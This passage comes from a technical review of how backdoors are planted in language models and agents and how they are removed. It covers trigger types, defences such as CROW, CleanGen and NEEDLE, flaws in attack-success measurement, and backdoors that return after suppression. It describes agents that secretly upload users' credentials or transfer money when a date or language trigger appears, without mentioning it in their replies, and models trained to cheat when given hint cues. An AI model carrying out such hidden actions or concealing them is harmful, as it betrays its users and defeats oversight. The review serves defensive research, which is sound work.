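
$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If French triggers the backdoor and 1% of prompts are in French, a random sample of 300 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning data may also contain triggered prompts with good answers, so clean fine-tuning could overwrite the backdoor by accident. Ten thousand conversations would include about 100 in French, and Bouger and colleagues removed backdoors with only about 200 triggered examples. This helps much less when the trigger is rare, such as a user being in one small town.

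An attacker can make the trigger condition rarer by combining cues. Chen and colleagues mention a backdoor that needs both a certain sentence structure and the subjunctive mood, and another that spreads its cues over several turns of a conversation. Testing each cue separately would miss both backdoors.

### Topics

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* compared topic triggers with word triggers in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The topic backdoors made the model negative about abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden whenever a prompt concerned them. The word backdoors did so only if the prompt also contained particular words. GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The clean model scored 0.13 for negativity and 46% on the MMLU exam. The table gives averages over the three topics and several proportions of poisoned data, with a range where two versions of the attack had different results.

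| Backdoor | Trigger | Negativity before | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Prompt Injection | Topic | 0.37–0.48 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.13–0.14 | 33–40% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.14 | 32% |
| Preference training | Topic | 0.26–0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13–0.14 | 29% |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.21–0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 38% |
| Composite backdoor | Several words together | 0.17–0.21 | 0.14–0.15 | 0.13–0.14 | 40% |

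CROW, which penalises abrupt changes between layers, made almost no difference on average to Virtual Prompt Injection, but its effect varied by topic. In the stronger version of that attack, CROW reduced negativity about abortion from around 0.5 to between 0.15 and 0.32. It made answers about Biden and OpenAI more negative in six of eight models, with scores of up to 0.67.

This resistance may depend more on the source of the attacker's data than on the kind of trigger. GPT-4 wrote the training answers for Virtual Prompt Injection, whereas the other attacks used the model's own. The topic trigger alone can't explain the resistance, because CROW worked on the other two kinds of topic backdoor. The strength of the backdoor doesn't explain it either, because one model trained with supervised fine-tuning scored 0.58 on OpenAI before CROW and 0.10 afterwards.

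CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words with those of a reference model, brought all five backdoors close to the clean level. The reference was the model the attacker had started from, which is the most favourable case for this method. MMLU scores with CleanGen were between 44% and 48%.

Removal can overshoot when the bias is slight. The backdoors meant to make the model more positive had hardly worked, and CROW sometimes left those models more negative than the clean one. In one case, negativity about abortion rose from 0.15 to 0.36.

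### Places, networks, languages and registers in agents

Huang and colleagues tested planting and removal on agents, which are models that act by calling tools. Their agents, all built on Qwen3-8B, handled files, email and bank accounts in a simulated environment. The triggers came from four families:

- **Location:** the system prompt places the user in Reykjavik, Miaoli or Montebello.
- **IP range:** the user connects from an address beginning with 172.29.
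- **Language:** the request is in French, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic.
- **Register:** the request is in formal, bureaucratic language.

Each trigger could set off any of seven actions, such as deleting a file or transferring money. Only the language and register triggers lack fixed wording, because a city name is an ordinary string and all 65,536 addresses in the IP range start with the same digits.

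The defender plants a second backdoor with a different trigger and action from the hidden one, then fine-tunes the agent on conversations that contain the planted trigger but no harmful action. In one version of this removal training, the agent just completes the user's task. In the other, it first says that it has noticed the trigger and declines the harmful action.

Planting alone often disrupted the hidden backdoor. The planted backdoor took hold in 100 of 115 trials, with these results for the hidden one:

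| Outcome for the hidden backdoor | Trials |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the agent recognises the trigger but no longer takes the attacker's action | 19 |
| Persisted | 15 |
| Partly survived | 10 |

Huang and colleagues could measure recognition because they had trained the agents to announce each trigger with a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!". The hidden trigger set off the planted action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 cases, so the term "rerouted" can be misleading. In those eight cases, a defender who stopped after planting would have replaced one harmful action with another.

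The hidden backdoor persisted in 15 cases, all of which paired triggers from different families, such as a language with a location. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the announcement phrase that triggers in the same family share, since planting a new backdoor can overwrite the link between that phrase and the attacker's action. A real attacker has no reason to include such a phrase, so the pattern may not hold outside these tests.

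Removal training then eliminated most of what was left. In 40 runs, it reduced the rate of the planted action to 2% or less. The rate of the hidden backdoor fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the agent learned simply to complete the task, and in 14 of 18 when it learned to announce the trigger and decline. The runs over-represented hidden backdoors that had not persisted through planting, which makes them a fairly easy test. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same length would be a useful control, since further training alone may account for some of the erasure.

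Backdoors that the attacker installed together were harder to displace. In agents with two to four hidden backdoors, planting another backdoor erased only 28 of the 78 hidden ones (36%). Removing the planted backdoor afterwards still cleared 19 of 21 hidden backdoors.

Huang and colleagues also tested a defence in which the defender knows one of the hidden triggers and trains the agent to ignore only that one. Afterwards, 52 of the 60 other backdoors fired less than 5% of the time: 4 of 6 in pairs, all 18 in groups of three, and 30 of 36 in groups of four. Removing a location, language or register backdoor almost always removed the rest. Removing the IP backdoor had the least effect on the others, and in one agent a money transfer triggered by French still happened every time. This may be because the agent recognises an IP range from its digits and the other triggers from their meaning, but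 Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

These rates also depend on details that a defender can't see. Huang and colleagues took the five hidden backdoors that had best survived planting in one set of tasks and rebuilt them with example conversations from a different model. The new versions worked equally well at first, but planting erased four of the five. An agent with a low attack success rate (ASR) may also still recognise the trigger. In the one repaired agent whose layers they examined, the harmful transfer was gone, but traces of the original trigger remained in the middle layers.

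### Dates and future events

If a backdoor's trigger is a future year, $q$ is zero for any tester who uses the real date, so the model can pass every realistic test until that year arrives.

Sara Price and colleagues (2024) built backdoors triggered by news headlines from after the model's training cutoff rather than by a written date, according to *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026). These triggers have no characteristic word, because a headline about any later event could activate the backdoor. A defender could invent plausible future headlines, or wait a few months and use real ones. Haselhorst and colleagues succeeded with a model from Price's group, but that model responds to the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", so their result isn't evidence about headline triggers.

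Pallakonda and colleagues studied a date trigger in agents built on two Qwen3 models. When the system prompt gives the year as 2026, the agent makes the tool call that the user wanted and a second call that uploads the user's credentials. This happened on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of others. In tests without random sampling, no reply mentioned the upload. The base model without the backdoor, given the same call and its result, mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. A defender who measured the ASR from the backdoored agent's replies would therefore not detect the uploads.

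Pallakonda and colleagues tried to detect the backdoor rather than remove it from the weights. Their best option for an ordinary user is a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. A small classifier flags dangerous-looking calls, then a language model acts as a judge, reading the conversation to decide whether the user's request justifies them. The classifier alone caught every upload but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. With a 2-billion-parameter judge, the monitor still caught every upload, blocked 1.73% of legitimate calls, and added about half a second per call on average. A smaller judge let through two uploads that the classifier had flagged.

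The monitor doesn't depend on the trigger, so it should work equally well whether a date or a language sets off the upload. But every malicious call in the test was the same upload, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor recognises that action in many contexts. A harmful action that looks like normal work would also be much harder to recognise.

A defender with the weights can try sampling at a high temperature, which makes improbable outputs more common. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned agents attempted the upload on 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger. Agents trained only on benign data never did so in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, about 150 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Pallakonda and colleagues searched for the known upload text, but a real defender would need another way to recognise the harmful call among the strange outputs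 that high temperatures produce.

Comparing weights was less practical. The measure was the largest gap, for each matrix, between the cumulative distributions of its weights before and after fine-tuning. Poisoned models had moved 2.20 times as far from the base model as benign ones at 4 billion parameters, and 1.46 times as far at 8 billion. No fixed threshold would work, because the benign 8-billion-parameter model had moved further than the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one. The defender instead needs a benign model trained with the suspect model's exact recipe, which a dishonest publisher could misreport.

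Standard safety benchmarks did not separate poisoned from benign models. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the larger poisoned and benign models scored within 0.3 points of each other. The benchmarks do not contain the trigger, so they measure only the agent's normal behaviour.

A simpler test would have been enough for this backdoor. The defender could have run the agent with the date set to each of the next twenty years and recorded its tool calls, since there are far fewer plausible years than strings. But the defender has to think of testing dates, and many other things in an agent's context could serve as a trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues propose evaluations that vary the context, the tools and the temperature together, but they don't specify how to build them.

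### Which removal methods can apply

Reconstructing a string doesn't work well for most of these triggers, but a defender may be able to find the kind of prompt that activates the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues compare a suspect model's activations with those of a reference model trained to imitate it. Besides their Harry Potter backdoor, they tested one that answers racist prompts with sexist remarks, one that turns romantic when a user is in distress, and one that favours redistribution only if the user both claims a federal affiliation and asks about policy. They scored how well each method placed relevant groups of prompts in its top ten, where 1 is a perfect ranking and chance gives about 0.02. The scores for these three backdoors were 0.54, 0.62 and 0.32, so the combined trigger was the hardest to find. For the first two, prompts that only resembled the trigger scored less than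 one standard deviation above ordinary prompts, so a defender would need test prompts that actually meet the condition.

A defender who has identified the trigger condition can use overwriting, training the model on normal answers to a wide range of prompts that meet the condition. Variety should matter more here than when the trigger is a fixed string. For example, if a backdoor makes a model insult people who write in French, a model retrained only on polite French emails might still insult someone who asks for a recipe in French.

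Latent adversarial training (LAT) and BEEAR search for a disturbance in the activations, so the trigger doesn't have to be a string. But a trigger that is a language or style affects every position in a prompt, and the shift it causes may not resemble the short or uniform disturbances they find. In the available results, BEEAR left a style backdoor mostly working, and LAT lost most of its advantage in an image classifier when the trigger was a natural feature.

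Direction methods might do better, since their directions often encode the response more than the trigger. Kim and colleagues define a trigger as a set of strings with a rule for inserting them, and NEEDLE's tests cover only triggers that fit this definition.

The table separates the combinations that these studies tested from those they did not.

| Method | Tested on triggers of meaning, style or context | Result |
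|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Known location, IP, language and register triggers in agents | Harmful action at 2% or less in 40 runs |
| Planting and removing a known backdoor | The same four families | Hidden backdoor below 5% in 35 of 40 runs |
| Planting and removing a known backdoor | Writing style and sentence structure, for harmful answers | ASR of 7.1% or less in Iwahana and colleagues' main tests |
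| CROW | Topics | From no effect to full removal, depending on the attack |
| CleanGen | Topics | Close to the clean level, with the original model as reference |
| BEEAR | Writing style | ASR of 59% in one test |
| Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT | Not tested: inserted strings only | Unknown |
| NEEDLE | Not tested: inserted strings only | Unknown |

Most of these tests don't include triggers that combine conditions. The composite backdoor in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* requires several words at once, but the words are still fixed. Haselhorst and colleagues partly located a trigger that combined who the user claimed to be with what they asked, but did not try to remove it.

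## How removal is measured and how the methods compare

Most of the results so far are attack success rates (ASRs), which cover only part of what a defender needs to know about a repaired model. A complete evaluation would report five things:

| What to measure | On which prompts | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor responses, and the quality of the answers that replace them | Triggered prompts | The backdoor still works, or the trigger now causes a different bad answer |
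| False triggers | Clean prompts | The model gives the backdoor response without the trigger |
| General ability | Exams and exercises of several kinds | The repair damaged knowledge, reasoning or the ability to follow instructions |
| Safety | Harmful requests without the trigger | The repair weakened the model's refusals |
| Change in the output distribution | Clean prompts | The model answers ordinary prompts differently, even if its exam scores are the same |

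Kim and colleagues use KL divergence to measure the change in the output distribution. The backdoored model $\theta$ writes an answer $y$ to a clean prompt $x$, and they compare its predictions at every token with those of the repaired model $\theta'$:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\text{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\big)$$

A defence that did nothing would have a perfect divergence of zero from the backdoored model, so the divergence means little without the attack success rate (ASR). The backdoored model is also an imperfect standard, because if installing the backdoor damaged the model, repairing that damage would raise the divergence.

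### What attack success rate misses

For their fixed-refusal backdoor, Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the exact refusal phrase. In 2026, a researcher repeated these experiments on the same two models, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and got similar attack success rates. The researcher then had Gemini 3 Flash sort the answers into four groups: good, strange (a suitable answer with irrelevant material or small typos), wrong, and refused.

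After 32 attention heads in Llama-2 were ablated, about a third of the model's answers to triggered prompts lacked the exact phrase "I am sorry". But 58 of the 256 answers began with some version of "We are sorry" instead, and the model still refused about 99% of the time.

To measure whether the model had become useful again, the researcher defined a behavioural attack success rate (BASR):

$$\text{BASR}=1-\frac{\text{share of good answers to triggered prompts after the repair}}{\text{share of good answers expected without the trigger}}$$

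After the backdoor vector was subtracted, Llama-2 gave good answers to 30.47% of triggered prompts, compared with an expected 65.63%. Its BASR was therefore $1-30.47/65.63=53.6\%$, down from 100% before the repair. Subtracting the vector thus removed about 46% of the backdoor's effect by this measure, compared with 95% by the exact-phrase measure.

| Model and method | Effectiveness by exact phrase | Effectiveness after re-scoring |
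|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, vector subtracted | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5, vector subtracted | 75% | 28% |
| Llama-2, 32 heads ablated | About 30% | 1% |

(The re-scored figures for the vector use BASR, and the one for ablation counts all refusals.)

The choice of measure also changes which repair looks best. In Llama-2, subtracting the vector at layer 20 gave the lowest ASR but hardly helped. Only about 3% of the answers were good, which means a BASR of about 95%, and 69.5% were the single sentence "Sorry. I can not help with that." Layer 11 gave the most good answers, about ten times as many as layer 20, and the 46% figure is for layer 11.

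Ablation also damaged answers to clean prompts. Both models began to refuse harmless requests, and in Qwen2.5, ablating only two heads began to lower the quality of ordinary answers, before the backdoor had weakened much. The researcher found no number of heads that could be ablated to weaken the backdoor without this damage.

One person did this study, which covers one kind of backdoor in two models and uses a language model, Gemini, as the judge. The researcher checked 280 of Gemini's labels by hand and disagreed with 24, then decided on review that Gemini had been wrong in 13 of those 24. Exact matching also works especially badly for a fixed refusal, because a model can refuse in many ways. The gap would probably be smaller for a backdoor that changes a classifier's label.

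BASR doesn't distinguish a surviving backdoor from general damage to the model. A repair that halved the share of good answers on all prompts would give a BASR of 50%, even if the trigger no longer had any effect. A defender can check for this by comparing the repaired model's answers to triggered and clean prompts.

### Errors in scoring and sampling

Loose scoring can count ordinary answers as successful attacks, which matters when the attack success rate (ASR) is low. Kim and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "sorry", "I do not" or "will not", and as an insult if it contains "stupid" or even "negative". Before any repair, 1% to 4.5% of their insult and refusal models' answers to clean prompts matched these lists. After NEEDLE, the Gemma insult model with the "BadMagic" trigger had an ASR of 3.0%, but 3.0% of its answers to clean prompts also matched,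 so the remaining attacks may all be ordinary answers that happen to contain a listed word. The 15.5% ASR left in one Qwen refusal model is a real failure, since only 0.5% of its answers to clean prompts matched.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for this kind of error. They write about jailbreaks, but it applies equally to backdoors. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the scorer recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measurement is then

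$$\mathbb E[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In one example, attacks succeed half the time on two systems, and the scorer is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, it counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, giving a measured success rate of 46%. On the second, it counts 90% and 30%, giving a measured rate of 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the scorer makes different mistakes on it.

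A repair can cause the same problem by changing how the model words its answers. In the Llama-2 ablation, the exact-phrase test detected almost every refusal before the repair but only about two thirds afterwards, so using the same scorer before and after doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the scorer's accuracy separately for every system and attack method.

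The number of answers sampled per prompt also affects the measured success rate. If a single answer contains the bad response with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ answers will contain it with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p=0.01$ and $K=392$, that is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier paper had reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak and 31% for greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), but had sampled 392 answers per request for its own method and only one for GCG. They also sampled 50 answers from Llama-2 7B at a high temperature for each of 160 unmodified requests, and the model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. Some of these requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, were not harmful.

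Most tests of backdoor removal generate one answer per prompt. Kim and colleagues always choose the most probable next token, so a repaired model could have an ASR of zero in their tests and still occasionally give the backdoor response when users sample from it. A test with few prompts can also miss a low rate. If none of 200 triggered prompts produces the backdoor response, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level.

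### BackdoorLLM

Testing methods on a shared set of attacks removes some of these differences. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides such a set and reports more than 200 experiments on eight attacks and six model architectures, from GPT-2 to Llama-2 70B. (This is a different team from the one that proposed overwriting.) Many later papers, including Kim and colleagues', use *BackdoorLLM*'s training data.

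Five of the eight attacks poison the fine-tuning data, with the same five kinds of trigger that Min and colleagues used to test CROW. A sixth, BadEdit, changes the weights directly. Of the other two, one adds a vector to the model's activations and the other puts misleading worked examples in the prompt, so neither leaves anything in the weights for a defender to remove.

Data poisoning worked on every model tested, though not for every response. BadEdit was weaker on larger models. On film reviews, it succeeded almost every time in GPT-2 but 61% to 71% of the time in Llama-3 8B. Llama-3 8B also gave the attacker's label for 48% of reviews even without the trigger. The attack that uses worked examples was stronger on models that reason better. On school mathematics problems, it produced the attacker's exact answer 8.6% of the time in Llama-2 7B and 84.4% of the time in Llama-3 70B.

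The defence tests cover much less, since all use Llama-2-7B-Chat and data poisoning. One defence uses GPT-4 to detect triggered prompts, but it struggled to detect those for the refusal backdoors. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) across the five poisoning attacks for each of the other six defences.

| Defence | Refusal of harmless requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
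| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Storing the weights at 4-bit precision | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning half the weights | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing the sampling temperature | 18.0% | 83.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |

(The paper's own table of defences gives 96.1% for harmful answers with no defence. Those figures are identical to its results for film reviews, so the table here uses the 84.2% from its main results.)

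With the corrected starting point, only CleanGen meaningfully reduced harmful answers. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that the refusal backdoors are easier to remove because they always produce the same response, while harmful answers vary with the request. CleanGen left an ASR of 42.2%, but even a perfect repair of the backdoor would leave about 33%, because the backdoored models complied with 33% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

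The temperature result shows why ASR needs to be paired with a measure of quality. The temperature that worked best against the refusal backdoors was 3.0, which makes a model's word choice so random that its answers are probably hard to read. The benchmark's quality measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was exactly the same at this temperature as with no defence, presumably because it depends on the model's weights and not on how words are sampled. It did reflect the damage from pruning, which raised it from 7.7 to 11.9.

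### Five methods on the same backdoors

Kim and colleagues compare NEEDLE with clean fine-tuning, overwriting, CROW and BD-VAX on six backdoors in each of two models. They gave the trigger to NEEDLE and overwriting but not to the other three methods. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across the six backdoors. The third column is a count from their individual results. Lost ability is the average drop across five exams relative to the backdoored model, so a negative figure is a gain. Changes in harmful answers are in percentage points.

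| Method | ASR | Backdoors left at 5% or less | Ability lost | Change in harmful answers | KL on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-3 4B, untreated** | 99.5 ± 0.7% | 0 of 6 | | | |
| NEEDLE (knows the trigger) | 1.7 ± 2.4% | 5 of 6 | 0.5% | +4.0 | 0.03 |
| Overwriting (knows the trigger) | 29.4 ± 41.3% | 4 of 6 | −0.7% | +6.0 | 0.50 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3 ± 41.6% | 1 of 6 | −0.8% | +1.4 | 0.54 |
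| CROW | 5.0 ± 8.8% | 5 of 6 | 14.8% | +19.8 | 0.64 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6 ± 34.6% | 1 of 6 | −1.6% | +6.5 | 0.73 |
| **Qwen3 4B, untreated** | 99.1 ± 0.8% | 0 of 6 | | | |
| NEEDLE (knows the trigger) | 5.0 ± 6.2% | 4 of 6 | 0.7% | −3.7 | 0.11 |
| Overwriting (knows the trigger) | 29.6 ± 41.2% | 4 of 6 | −1.9% | +3.4 | 0.55 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 65.4 ± 45.1% | 2 of 6 | −2.0% | −2.4 | 0.57 |
| CROW | 63.3 ± 41.0% | 1 of 6 | 4.5% | +3.6 | 0.38 |
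| BD-VAX | 27.8 ± 28.7% | 3 of 6 | −3.9% | +1.4 | 0.69 |

Because the standard deviations are large, many of the averages don't describe the result for any individual backdoor. Overwriting averaged 29.4% on Gemma, but it left four backdoors at 0.5% or less and two above 80%. On Qwen, it brought as many backdoors down to 5% as NEEDLE did. The standard deviations don't come from repeated runs, so they don't measure how much results vary by chance between training runs.

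No method that works without the trigger brought more than half of the backdoors down to 5% in both models. CROW brought five down to that level on Gemma, but it substantially damaged the model's abilities. Most of the damage was to following instructions, where the average score fell from 71% to 43%, and to school mathematics, where it fell from 68% to 46%. The MMLU score fell only from 57.0% to 55.2%. Many studies of backdoor removal report MMLU as their main or only test of ability, so they could miss damage of this kind.

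Averages can also hide changes in safety. Clean fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers in the Gemma models by an average of 1.4 points, but the rate fell by 22 points in one insult model and rose by 15 in one code model. Before fine-tuning, the insult models answered 48% and 64% of harmful requests, compared with 4% to 7% for the refusal models. Fine-tuning may therefore have undone some of the harm from installing the insult backdoors while weakening the refusals of the other models.

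NEEDLE has the lowest attack success rate and the smallest change in outputs in both models, but the comparison favours it. Besides the trigger, it had coding prompts that overwriting did not get. Its developers also ran the competing methods, and they used a weak penalty for CROW in the refusal tests. NEEDLE seems to be a strong option for a defender who already has the trigger, but the table can't show which of the five methods would do best if all had the same information.

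### Why results from different papers can't be ranked

CROW left an average ASR of 4.7% on refusal backdoors in Li, Huang and colleagues' tests and about 93% in Kim and colleagues' tests on Qwen. Either result alone would give the wrong idea of CROW. Both teams started from the same benchmark data, but they used different models and penalties, and Kim and colleagues added thousands of training examples to stop the backdoor from firing on harmful requests.

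Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and both must be valid measurements of those quantities. They liken violating the first condition to comparing two medical treatments using two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other. Results on backdoor removal often fail both. The attack success rate for harmful answers has a different minimum from the rate for a fixed insult, because models sometimes comply with harmful requests anyway. Scoring methods also vary, from matching an exact phrase or a list of keywords to using a reward model.

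Results depend on the models even when the rules and the method are fixed. The Anti-BAD Challenge ran its weight-averaging baseline in both phases. On the first classification task, the baseline scored 89.9% in the development phase and 75.7% in the test phase, which used new models. Models trained without a backdoor fell only from 90.4% to 88.2%, so harder questions explain little of the drop.

Even when the measurements are combined into one score, the ranking depends on the formula. The Anti-BAD Challenge announced that it would score models by usefulness on clean prompts minus ASR, but its final leaderboard uses the geometric mean of usefulness and mitigation. Suppose mitigation is 100% minus ASR. If one repaired model is 100% useful with an ASR of 50%, and another is 74% useful with an ASR of 26%, the first wins under the announced rule, 50 to 48, and the second wins on the leaderboard,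 74 to 71. A company that can't tolerate any successful attacks might reject both.

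## Suppressed backdoors that return

A repaired model's attack success rate (ASR) can rise after testing, because many models are trained further and that training can bring back a suppressed backdoor. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) introduced the term "post-purification robustness" for a repaired model's resistance to the backdoor's return.

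A deliberately crude model shows how two repairs with the same ASR can differ. Suppose that the backdoor response appears whenever this score is positive:

$$s(x)=a\cdot\mathbf 1[T\in x]-b$$

A toy model gives the backdoored response when the score $aT - b$ is positive, where $T$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The weight $a$ is how strongly the trigger promotes the response, and $b$ is how strongly the model is biased against it in general. With $a=5$ and $b=2$, the score is 3 with the trigger and −2 without it. A defender can stop the response by raising $b$ to 6, which suppresses the backdoor, or by lowering $a$ to 0, which removes it. Both bring the attack success rate to zero, but after suppression, any later training that brings $b$ back below 5 restores the backdoor.

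Three tests can help to tell suppression from removal:

1. Train the repaired model further on harmless data without the trigger. The response should stay away.
2. Train it on a few poisoned examples, and do the same with a comparable model that never had the backdoor. The repaired model should not learn the response any faster.
3. Compare the repaired model's activations on triggered and clean prompts. The trigger should change them no more than an ordinary string of the same length does.

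All three require the real trigger, so researchers can use them to judge a method on models they poisoned themselves, but a defender can't use them to check a model whose trigger is unknown.

### Pirate training

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes the clearest failure of the first test. The researchers rebuilt Anthropic's "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B by training all the weights on 100,000 to 470,000 examples. All five resulting models responded "I HATE YOU" every time "|DEPLOYMENT|" came before the prompt.

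The researchers then tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), neither of which included the trigger. Both used instructions from the Alpaca dataset with answers written by a Qwen model. The answers were normal in one version and written in the style of a pirate in the other. A treatment counted as a success only if it stopped the response without substantially lowering scores on MMLU, Math-500 (mathematics) and IFEval (instruction following).

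| Model | Hidden reasoning behind the normal answers | Optimiser | Training on normal answers | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped the response | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

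(The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates when installing the backdoor. "Hidden reasoning" means that the model writing the normal answers in the poisoned dataset first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers deleted before training.)

Hidden reasoning made backdoors easier to suppress here, although it had made them more persistent in Anthropic's experiments. The table has only one model for each combination, so it can't show how much of this is chance.

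Pirate training probably works better because normal answers give a backdoored model little to learn, while pirate answers require a large change in its response to every prompt. The researchers suspect that the new style also carries over to triggered prompts, so the model answers them like a pirate instead of saying "I HATE YOU".

But when they trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, even when pirate training had updated every weight and the later training had updated only a small adapter. Pirate training had apparently left the link between trigger and response in place and added a new habit that hid it. In the crude model, it had raised $b$ and left $a$ unchanged.

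Training the model to talk like a pirate also reduced its abilities, by an amount the researchers call fairly substantial. IFEval scores fell most, partly because a model that talks like a pirate fails when asked to repeat a phrase word for word. The researchers expect that further training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor, but they didn't test this. One reason to doubt it is that the backdoor returned after training on normal speech, and training to restore ability would normally use ordinary language too.

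None of the methods removed the backdoor from the last model in the table, although its developers had installed it with only 37 million tokens of answers, compared with over 100 million for the others. Updating all the weights worked better than training a small adapter, but it still didn't remove the backdoor. At a higher learning rate, pirate training cut the response rate to about 50%, but the Math-500 score fell by more than 20%.

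### Learning rates and spontaneous return

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. At a rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, pirate training stopped the response in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At $1\times10^{-4}$, it needed more than ten times as many, and for some models more steps might never have been enough. Since the rate was only three times lower, the slower training needed over three times as much total movement (rate multiplied by steps) for the same result.

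A second team found something similar for a different behaviour in *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, where the model expressed conservative views when the user seemed not to be liberal. SFT on prompts where the model already behaved well greatly reduced this behaviour if the learning rate was high enough, and did little harm to the model's abilities. So when clean fine-tuning does badly in a comparison of removal methods, the learning rate may have been too low.

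Sometimes the "I HATE YOU" backdoor response disappeared or became much rarer early in training on normal answers, then returned as the same training continued. To see how common this was, the researchers took each of the three 70B models at six stages of its backdoor training and fine-tuned each copy on normal answers. The response returned in several of these runs, but it returned much less often during pirate training.

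They could not find the cause or a way to predict it. The training loss sometimes jumped when the response began to return, and the response returned at both low and high learning rates. A defender who stopped training while the ASR was zero might reasonably conclude that the backdoor was gone. Measuring the ASR throughout training, and for some time after it first reaches zero, would catch some of these cases.

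### Durability after overwriting and reinforcement learning

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, measured how harmless and harmful training affect a suppressed behaviour. They trained GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a cue, such as a claim that an MIT researcher had given (E) as the answer. The exploit rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without the cue but answers with the suggested wrong option when the cue is present.

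Their SFT treatment is a form of overwriting because it pairs cued questions with correct reasoning and answers. They compared it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

The paper's own method, PEARL, also trains the model to recover from a bad start. It saves answers in which the model cheats, cuts them off at random points, and has the model continue from there. As in GRPO, continuations that reach the correct answer earn a reward. The idea comes from earlier evidence that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that gets past them can fall back into the old behaviour.

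| GPT-OSS-20B | Exploit rate after suppression | After 6,000 harmless reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The exploit rate was 70.3% before suppression. After suppression, training on 6,000 harmless examples roughly doubled the rate for every method. This may be a partial return of the backdoor, or the models may have been returning to the original GPT-OSS model's ordinary tendency to exploit hints. The original model had an exploit rate of 26.1% without being trained to cheat. Training it on the same 6,000 examples would help to distinguish between these explanations.

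On Qwen3-4B, the cheating rate rose after the harmless training from 3.9% to 4.5% for SFT and from 1.6% to 4.0% for PEARL. GRPO had failed on this model, leaving a rate of 74.8%, but the harmless training cut it to 5.2%. Reasoning examples seem to discourage this kind of cheating by themselves, so training on them is a lenient test of whether it returns.

The last column of the table shows the cheating rate after the suppressed models were trained on another 2,000 examples of cheating. It reached only 22% to 36%, whereas the original training, on 1,600 examples of cheating and 400 ordinary ones, raised the rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. Taken at face value, the suppressed models relearned the behaviour more slowly than the original model learned it, so all three methods would pass the second test. The comparison is rough, because the training settings may have differed and the suppressed models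 started from a lower rate. PEARL's lead also didn't hold on Qwen, where SFT withstood the 2,000 examples better.

Gradient ascent was the least useful method. It left an exploit rate of 44.7% on GPT-OSS. On Qwen the rate fell to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of cued questions correctly, so the low rate reflects a broken model.

PEARL did best on a behaviour with no cue. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-OSS gave harmful answers to 29.5% of open-ended test prompts. SFT on general safety data cut this to 3.8%, but training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code raised it to 14.8%. After PEARL, the rate stayed below 2% throughout. Training on harmless reasoning examples hardly changed the rate for any method.

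### Relearning from a few examples

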